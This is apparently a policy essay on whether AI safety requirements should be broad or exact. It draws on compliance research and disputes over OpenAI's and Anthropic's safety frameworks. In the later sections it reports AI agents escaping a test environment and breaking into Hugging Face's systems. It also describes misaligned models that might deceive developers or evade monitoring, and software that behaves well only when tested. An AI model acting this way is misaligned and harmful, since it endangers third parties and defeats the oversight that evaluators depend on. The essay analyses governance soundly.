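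People can also understand an exact requirement correctly and still look for a way around it. Feldman and Smith cite a 2003 review of accounting rules by Mark Nelson, who suggested that broader standards may constrain opportunists better because highly specific rules encourage them to search for safe harbours. A dishonest manager might therefore prefer an exact rule with a gap in it, while a well-meaning manager prone to wishful thinking would do more harm with a vague standard. Companies seldom know which kind of manager they have, and the same person may behave like either, depending on how close the launch is.

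### Specificity as a signal of distrust

The argument that exact requirements can offend people draws heavily on *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. In their experiment, an "agent" with 120 points chose how many to give to a "principal", who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a low minimum or leave the choice free.

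An agent who gives x keeps 120 − x, and the principal receives 2x. Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum than when left free, as though they resented the lack of trust. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when constrained, so setting a minimum would always benefit the principal if all agents were selfish.

Whether control benefits the principal therefore depends on the mix of selfish and generous agents. In a hypothetical example, a minimum of 10 raises a selfish agent's gift from 0 to 10 and lowers a generous agent's gift from 30 to 20. The principal loses from setting the minimum if more than half of the agents are generous, and gains if fewer than half are.

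Later evidence suggests the effect is smaller. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They also found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefits of control.

A minimum payment is a fairly crude proxy for detailed wording. Eileen Chou and colleagues tested wording directly, in work contracts. A specific clause might require a worker to "notify within one hour", and a general one to do so "as soon as possible". In nine field and laboratory experiments, reported in *The Goldilocks Contract* (2017), they found that less specific contracts made people more persistent, creative and cooperative, because they felt more autonomous and more interested in the work.

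Chou and colleagues found that general wording helped only when the contract still provided enough structure, and only in clauses that control the worker, not in technical clauses that coordinate the work. The difference between the two kinds of clause may explain why specific instructions improved performance in Boussalis and colleagues' experiment, since a list of error types reads as help with the task.

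An AI evaluator would probably take a detailed protocol for test T the same way, but an instruction to report any anomaly within one hour might feel more like surveillance. Still, a one-hour deadline lets everyone see when a report is late, whereas "as soon as possible" lets a reluctant employee wait for one more test run. These experiments did not measure that advantage. A company could keep the deadline and explain why it needs one, though nobody has shown that an explanation stops people from taking offence.

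### A code of ethics and software developers

The experiment closest to AI work tested whether a broad code of ethics affects decisions in software development. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, updated its 1992 code of ethics in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the updated code with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

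Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most based on questions that developers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

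The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only during emissions tests. Among professionals, 43% of those who had the code said they would build software to evade the test, compared with 38% of those without it. (The published table labels the answers only A and B, but the counts fit the other results only if A means building the software.) For an AI developer, building a product to behave well only when tested would be among the most serious ways to undermine a safety evaluation.

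The experiment was small enough to miss a useful effect, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, 71% of professionals with the code chose the more popular answer, against 59% without it. With groups of 49 and 56 people, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points. The gap among students was similar (79% against 68%). These figures don't show that the code changed attitudes to reporting, but they are consistent with a fairly large change.

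McNamara and colleagues compared two broad standards, a single sentence about ethics and a longer document about ethics, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of exact instructions. It does suggest that a company gains little by replacing a vague sentence with a longer vague document.

Earlier experiments on codes of conduct had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions with a code, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore probably overstates the case when it treats the ACM result as part of a consistent body of evidence that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, says that such codes often lack guidance people can act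 on in their daily work.

A concrete case may have influenced the students more than the code did. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, nineteen mentioned Dieselgate. None of them had been willing to build the cheat, and students who did not mention Dieselgate were significantly more willing to (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign knowledge of the story, so the students who recognised it may already have cared more about ethics. Still, the result fits Boussalis and colleagues' finding that people do better with specific guidance, and an AI company could easily attach accounts of past failures to a broad requirement.

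### What carries over to expert teams

No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a safety requirement for people who build or test frontier AI models. Self-serving interpretation is the result most likely to hold for them, since it appeared when people stood to gain as little as 15 pence, and AI staff may stand to gain a great deal of money and prestige from a release. Unlike Molleman and colleagues' participants, they also face lawsuits, dismissal and public embarrassment, which could make some of them more cautious.

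Expertise might help, since Puntiroli and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Seeing Through the Fog* that the ability to resolve ambiguity reduces dishonesty. A skilled evaluator can often tell whether a colleague ran a test badly, which removes one excuse. But nobody yet knows how much testing is enough for a new model, so experts are about as free as anyone else to believe what they want on that question. The tax professionals in Cuccia and colleagues' study also had experience in their field.

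Most of these experiments also studied people deciding alone, whereas an AI release involves evaluators, managers and often a review committee. A reviewer who gains nothing from the launch should be less inclined to interpret a requirement in its favor. But if everyone on the committee wants the launch, members may set one another the kind of bad examples that lowered compliance in the traffic-light task.

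The finding that examples help is harder to apply to AI companies. Boussalis and colleagues expect examples to help where people need information and guidance, but an experienced evaluator doesn't need a list to think of cyberattacks, though they might when tired. The editors could also find more errors by reading more carefully, because every error was on the page, whereas a careful team may miss a model's dangerous capability if nobody thinks of the right test.

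Distrust is probably the weakest reason for an AI company to avoid exact requirements. Participants in the control experiments were strangers in a brief game, and the person who set the minimum profited from it. Many safety staff want more testing than the product team does, and they may welcome an exact rule because they can hold a release manager to it, though the release manager is more likely to resent it.

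None of the experiments measured whether people actually told someone in authority about a problem. In the dilemma about reporting, participants said only what they would do. A large AI company could measure actual reporting at little cost by randomly assigning teams a broad, list-based or exact version of the same internal checklist, putting a known fault in each team's test file, and counting how many people mention it.

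## What happens when regulators leave the method to the firm

Unlike a student who reads a requirement in a laboratory, an engineer reads it in a company that has lawyers, competing departments and perhaps visits from an inspector, and that has years to settle into a way of complying. The field studies below capture some of these conditions, but they come from nursing homes, factories, restaurants, building sites and personnel departments, so applying them to AI developers is an extrapolation.

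*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes prescriptive regulation, which specifies what a firm must do, from performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Under management-based regulation, the firm must assess the risks of its own business and write its own plan for managing them. SB 53's framework duty is mostly management-based.

The usual argument for this approach is that firms know more than regulators. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, give the example of chemical accidents, which often come from interactions inside a plant that a regulator can't easily prevent by prescribing equipment or setting a target. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use case studies of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue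 that requiring firms to plan can work.

### Few standards and many rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that nursing home inspectors applied Australia's broad standards more consistently than American inspectors applied more precise rules. In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 standards negotiated by governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. These included respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". The Braithwaites themselves had doubted that anyone could apply such wording reliably. The United States had over 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules added, most American inspectors were checking more than a thousand.

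To test the Australian standards, an independent rater visited a sample of 50 homes at the same time as the official inspectors. The rater and the inspectors scored every standard on a three-point scale without consulting each other. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and the reliability coefficient for homes' total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency. The Braithwaites compared these results with three American studies that sent two teams to the same homes.

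| American study | Time between visits | Overlap in the violations cited |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | 30.5 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of all violations |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | None | Both teams cited 58% of all violations |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day | The second team cited 25% of what the first had cited |

The Australian percentages include cases where raters agreed that a home had met a standard, while the American ones count only violations, so the two aren't directly comparable. In Wisconsin, the teams cited 437 violations across 20 homes, and about 400 of them, or about 20 per home, were noticed by only one team. If each home were checked against 500 items, the teams would have agreed on about 480 of them, or about 96%, which would look better than the Australian result.

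The finding holds despite this objection because the Australian raters agreed about failures as often as about passes, and homes failed 12 of the 31 standards more than half the time. Some of the remaining gap may come from the design of the American studies, since the overlap was much higher when both teams visited together. The Braithwaites acknowledge that the samples were small and their hypothesis could be wrong.

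The researchers also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, which suggest why long lists of standards caused trouble. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of standards in mind. They formed an impression of what was wrong with a home, searched for a rule to cite, and marked the remaining standards as met without discussing them. One team marked every dietary standard as met because the home's dietary problems were too serious to check in the time available.

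The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose a citation that counted as a repeat violation or one with no real consequences. Australian teams had to discuss the evidence for and against compliance with each standard, then explain every rating to the home's managers.

Managers could exploit detailed procedures. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, a home could wheel in residents who were asleep. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," one American administrator told the Braithwaites. Procedures could also discourage inspectors from looking further. In a New York study, one inspector watched staff treat a bedsore and discovered that it was getting worse. The evaluators classed this as a departure from the protocol, which called only for a review of the resident's chart. An AI evaluator who finds a danger outside test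 T could get a similar response, so a company that wants to hear about such findings should probably say in the protocol that they count.

However, inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Inspectors on first visits in Australia consistently missed this problem. Two AI evaluators could similarly agree that a company had tested its model adequately, even though neither had tried hard to draw out what the model could do.

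Shared training also helped. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average. AI companies and regulators have no such shared understanding of "adequate" testing, so equally brief standards might work less well for them.

### Complicated rules in restaurants

Some kinds of detail seem to do more harm than others. Lehman, Cooil and Ramanujam studied hygiene rules in Santa Monica, California, using 1,011 inspections of 289 restaurants over three years. According to Vanderbilt University's *Why some rules are meant to be broken*, they measured a rule's complexity by how many components it had and how many connections it had to other rules. Restaurants broke complex rules more often, and they broke rules with both many components and many connections even more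 often than the two effects added together would predict.

After an inspector found a violation, restaurants were more likely to correct it if the rule had many components, and less likely if it had many connections to other rules. This may be because a restaurant can see what to repair from a list of components, but with a cross-reference it has to consult another rule.

Arithmetic also explains part of the higher violation rate. A restaurant that gets each component right 95% of the time, independently, complies with a one-part rule 95% of the time but with a five-part rule only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even though it is equally careful in both cases. An AI company that replaced "test adequately" with a list of dangers might likewise record more breaches without becoming less careful, and it would know which tests to add. A release checklist that refers staff to four other policies seems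 a worse design than such a list.

Giving inspectors a more structured form may have little effect on what they record. The Cato Institute's *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* describes a study of 95,087 restaurant inspections by 37 inspectors who worked both before and after a checklist was introduced. The checklist had no appreciable effect on the violations they recorded. These inspectors were already experienced, so the result is consistent with the suspicion that a list of examples helps novices more than experts.

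Consistency may matter more than format. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry and colleagues, 2018) found, in two experiments with hypothetical scenarios and surveys of two local governments, that people followed rules more when the rules were formal and when managers applied them consistently. Australia's broad standards met both conditions, since they were official written requirements and inspectors within a state mostly read them the same way.

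### Required plans and the people who use them

In the early 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law, for example, required a plan but did not set emissions limits or require particular equipment. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Those that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, describing an earlier presentation of the research, put the difference between these plants and comparable ones at nearly 60,000 pounds.

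A duty to write a plan can reduce pollution by making firms look for improvements. Coglianese and Nash explain that looking takes time and money, so a firm may never search for changes that would benefit both the environment and its profits. Once a law makes it look, it has good reason to carry out the profitable ones. The same reasoning implies that planning has limits. Many experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise thought the largest improvements need big investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that a planning duty alone would produce either. A similar duty might lead an AI developer to notice a cheap test it had forgotten, but would be much less likely to make it delay a profitable release.

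Factories also report their own releases, which weakens the evidence. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state programs, likewise found strong evidence that the programs affect pollution. But according to the same paper, closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Other management-based programs had weaker results. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary U.S. federal program, but many of their improvements came before it started. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved after the federal environmental agency set a public goal, but researchers credited much of this to the inspections and enforcement that followed. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system reported more improvement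 in energy use, recycling and spills than those without a system. The two groups did not differ significantly in other areas.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which it has applied to privacy case by case. The officers said this openness gave them influence inside their firms, because executives needed an expert to anticipate what the commission might object to next. State laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches also helped get executives' attention.

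An AI safety officer might gain influence from a broad duty in the same way, but only if executives expect someone to enforce it. There is also reason to discount the privacy officers' account, because they were describing their own importance and the interviews did not measure how companies handled personal data. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed technologists and lawyers and found that the privacy officers' ambitious ideas had often failed to reach the people designing products. An officer can therefore be influential at the top of a company even if few engineers would think to tell that officer about a problem.

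### Symbolic compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left much unclear about what an employer had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers responded. They created visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination policies. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and documents that signal compliance without changing the conduct at issue.

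Edelman's later work added the courts to the theory. Personnel specialists recommended grievance procedures and similar structures as protection against lawsuits, and more employers adopted them. As these structures became normal, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Employers therefore partly defined what the law required of them. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges' deference to these structures had increased over time.

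Symbolic structures can change how a company behaves, and Edelman did not claim otherwise. A company may appoint an equal-opportunity officer to impress a court and then find that the officer takes the job seriously. But the theory describes a real danger for AI. If every large developer has a safety committee and a framework with similar headings, a judge deciding what "appropriate" testing means might look at what the industry already does and accept the existence of a committee as evidence of care, even if it had never delayed a release.

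### A law that employers could place themselves outside

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The required calculation is fairly specific. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8.

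The law's weakness was its scope. It covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. The city's definition includes tools whose score an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different legal duties, depending on how each described its hiring process, and outsiders could not easily challenge these descriptions.

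Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3%. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered. An employer without a published audit may have used no tool of the kind the law regulates, decided that its tool was exempt, ignored the law, or put the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this inability to tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law.

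Some employers may also have completed an audit and kept it private. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost far more. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues examined reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination, possibly because employers with poor results didn't publish them. AI companies have a similar reason to keep bad test results private.

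Later research found more audits but little evidence that the system worked well. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) located 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and described how hard they were to find. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the city failed to define important terms, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided in practice what the law meant.

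The city could have corrected this by checking, but it mostly waited for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the responsible department. When that department assessed possible violations, it did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though it could have. It has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

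SB 53 mostly closes this gap by using numerical thresholds to define its scope, but the gap could reappear inside a company's framework. If a company promises extra safeguards only for models that give "meaningful" help to weapon-makers, it decides which models those are. Outsiders who see no extra safeguards can't tell whether the model didn't need them or the company broke its promise.

### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

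New Zealand's building code failed partly because the damage took years to appear. The performance-based code, adopted in the early 1990s, set requirements such as "adequate" resistance to moisture and left builders to decide how to meet them. Private certifiers could approve buildings in competition with local councils. Builders took up new wall claddings and designs, and many houses and apartments let in water that could not drain or dry out, which rotted timber frames behind walls that looked sound.

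Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), blamed weak accountability more than the idea of performance-based regulation. Nobody reliably checked whether new methods would work, and the people who approved a building were seldom held responsible when the damage appeared.

The code's specific provisions caused problems too, not just its broad wording. Councils had to accept certain building methods, called "acceptable solutions", as compliant. In the late 1990s these began to allow untreated timber frames, which rotted faster when wet. Because the methods were guaranteed to comply, the same mistake spread across many buildings. If AI regulators accept a particular test as sufficient, every developer may overlook whatever that test misses.

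### Four conditions

The cases differ in four ways that seem to affect whether discretion works: who knows most about the risk, who inspects, whether anyone can see the results, and whether someone inside the firm has the standing to insist on safety. The cases also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that these four explain the outcomes.

| Case | Who knew most | Who inspected | Visible results | Insider with standing | Outcome |
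|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian nursing homes | Homes, staff and residents | Teams on site | Mostly, though not medication errors | Directors of nursing | Consistent ratings |
| Pollution planning | Factories | Regulators, largely through factories' reports | Yes, in pounds released | Not studied | Larger reductions |
| Privacy in the US | Companies | A federal commission, case by case | Breaches, once announced | Privacy officers | Officers reported influence |
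| Employment discrimination in the US | Employers | Courts, after a lawsuit | Often unclear | Varied | Visible structures that courts accepted |
| New Zealand buildings | Often nobody | Councils and private certifiers | After years | Not studied | Leaks and rot |
| Hiring software in New York City | Vendors and employers | The city, mostly after complaints | Only in published audits | Not studied | Few published audits |
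| Santa Monica restaurants | Restaurants and inspectors | Inspectors on site | Mostly | Not studied | More violations of complex rules |

Inspection probably matters more than how broadly a standard is worded. Inspectors in Australia made broad standards work by talking to residents and following up what they heard, while New York City's officials missed problems even in documents they had. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing homes, found partial support for the idea that managers comply more when they expect inspectors to detect violations, but no support for an effect of the certainty or severity of punishment. This fits the laboratory finding that people respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size.

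AI developers only partly meet the condition on knowledge. They know far more than any regulator about their own models, which favours leaving the method to them. But they often don't know how to measure the danger they are supposed to reduce, whereas a factory manager can usually work out how to use less of a chemical. New Zealand's builders had a similar problem, because they were using new materials and had little experience of how these would behave in the rain.

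Whether developers meet the condition on inspection depends on where they operate. The EU, New York and Illinois have provided for outsiders to check on developers, but California has no reviewer, which makes its law the closest to Local Law 144. Even where a reviewer exists, reading a framework is a less direct check than visiting a nursing home. Reviewers would have a better chance of finding what the documents omit if they could test the model or ask evaluators what worried them.

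Observable results are the condition that AI developers meet least well. Users notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but the catastrophes that frameworks address are rare or have never happened, so a company with poor safeguards can look the same as a careful one for years. Test scores can substitute for results, but the developer usually chooses the tests and decides how much effort to put into them. Inspection therefore matters more, and regulators have reason to require an exact record of each test even if they let the developer choose which tests to run.

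The influence of safety staff varies from company to company. Some developers have a safety committee that reviews releases, but the committee's title is little evidence of whether managers would delay a launch on its advice. The privacy officers drew much of their influence from executives' fear of an outside regulator. A safety officer in California could point to a possible lawsuit by the Attorney General, but executives might reasonably ask how the Attorney General would learn of a violation.

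## How AI companies have read their own safety frameworks

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The two sides mostly agreed about what the company had done but disagreed about what the framework required.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But it could not rule this out, because the model was the first to pass its thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, so it chose to be cautious.

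A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the capability, risk and safeguards for each level. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the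 advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table's risk column, not its safeguards column. The risk column explains that a model with both abilities might get past OpenAI's monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other danger. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, because if only the combination is dangerous, there is less reason to guard against one ability alone. The critics' reading fits the text better, because other entries in the safeguards column state their own conditions, such as external deployment, and a drafter who wanted to make autonomy a condition could have stated it there.

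A second table in the framework is also ambiguous. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category. This could apply only to autonomous models, because of the row it is in. It could also apply to every model with High capability, because the sentence mentions no other condition, and would then have included the models that OpenAI already treated as High in biology.

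AI Lab Watch, an outside site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, published an interpretation of the clause before anyone was arguing about it. Its analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, and added "probably". This is fairly good evidence both that the critics' reading was the natural one and that OpenAI was right to call the wording unclear.

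OpenAI had advertised this version of the framework as "clearer operational guidance" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI's models had gone from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI therefore had time to notice the problem and good reason to check what it had promised to do at that threshold.

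### Whether the model was autonomous

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex complied with OpenAI's reading of its safety framework only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI wrote in its system card that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security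 company Irregular uses to measure how well a model plans and carries out multi-stage attacks.

With evidence like this, the result depends on what the company assumes by default. OpenAI assumed that the model had the dangerous cybersecurity ability because it could not rule it out, but that the model lacked the autonomy ability because it had not seen evidence of it. The framework does not specify a default for autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the framework would probably have required the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading, so its unannounced choice of default may have mattered more than the disputed phrase.

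OpenAI couldn't argue that it had met the requirement anyway. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### What followed in California

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed. If a court had adopted the critics' reading of the framework, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different reading would have been a weak defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failure to follow a framework. OpenAI might instead have argued that its note in the system card amended the framework. The act allows a company to amend its framework if it publishes and explains the change. But OpenAI's staff had probably been using the model before the note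 appeared.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law, which makes it unclear which of the two the Attorney General can enforce. In February, *Fortune* described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July it described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. A company with two documents could put its specific promises in one and its enforceable promises in the other, although no court has yet decided whether that would work.

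### The "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. The break-in did not trigger the disclosure or enforcement provisions of California's AI law, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

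Critics asked whether these models had reached "Critical", the framework's higher danger level. A model can reach it in cybersecurity by either of two routes:

- Working without human help, it can produce zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a "high level desired goal".

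Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading OpenAI's models qualified as Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend. But he told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*) that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since OpenAI could insist on evidence of the most serious class of exploit. Calvin also thought the unreleased model looked Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the designation but promised a technical report.

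A lawyer could argue over several phrases besides Johnston's. The other rows below give arguments that each side could make from the text.

| Words in the threshold | Why the July models might fall short | Why they might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | They may not have shown the most serious class of exploit. | Demanding every class would delay the label until after a disaster. |
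| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One company is not many, and a host for AI models may not be a critical system. | The threshold concerns what a model can do, not how many victims it has had. |
| "novel strategies" | A new combination of known methods is not a new strategy. | No human had devised the plan. |
| "high level desired goal" | The agents had a defined test to complete. | The test did not direct them to attack this company. |

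The "or" between the two routes weakens a defence based on severity levels, because a model that doesn't meet the first can still qualify by the second. However, OpenAI could point to how broad its definition of High is. It said in December 2025 that High included models able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The framework also counts a model as High if it automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, whereas the second route to Critical requires "hardened" targets and a "novel" strategy. The break-in was therefore strong evidence that the model was High and arguable evidence that it was Critical. Anyone applying the threshold has to decide what "reasonably", "many" and "novel" mean, even though its place in a table and the halt it triggers make it look like a rule.

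### How OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It said it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not explain how it had interpreted the disputed words or separately rate the unreleased model in the July incident.

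If a model reaches Critical, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It could argue that the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, not to one that might have. In February, though, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it might be High.

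Eleven days later, OpenAI went further, citing both the break-in and Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In the existing version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the rewrite was late or nearly late.

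OpenAI resumed the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began giving selected customers access to the model. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full cybersecurity capabilities.

Whether this sequence kept the promise to halt depends on what "specified" means. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. An engineer could tell from the text that development of a Critical model must stop, but not what would allow it to resume.

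### Anthropic's testing interval and its pledge to pause

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an exact requirement to retest models at least every three months as the company improved them. When Anthropic published version 2 in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It considered the added risk minimal and explained that it had used the time to improve the tests.

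The three-day delay in testing probably did no harm, but it was clearly a breach, and Anthropic reported it without being accused. If the policy had called for testing "at appropriate intervals", the company would have had nothing to admit. However, Anthropic also found that the short interval pushed its teams to prioritise frequent tests over good ones, and version 2 of the policy lengthened it to six months. Because anyone could see how much the company had loosened the requirement and why, the change was much easier to criticise than a reinterpretation of existing wording would have been.

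Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports in place of some fixed commitments.

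The old pledge already had an exception. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic had to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

The main argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also mention an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. This is plausible, since a duty to stop gives the people assessing a model a reason not to find a danger. But that is at least as good a reason to separate the assessors from the launch as it is to remove the pause.

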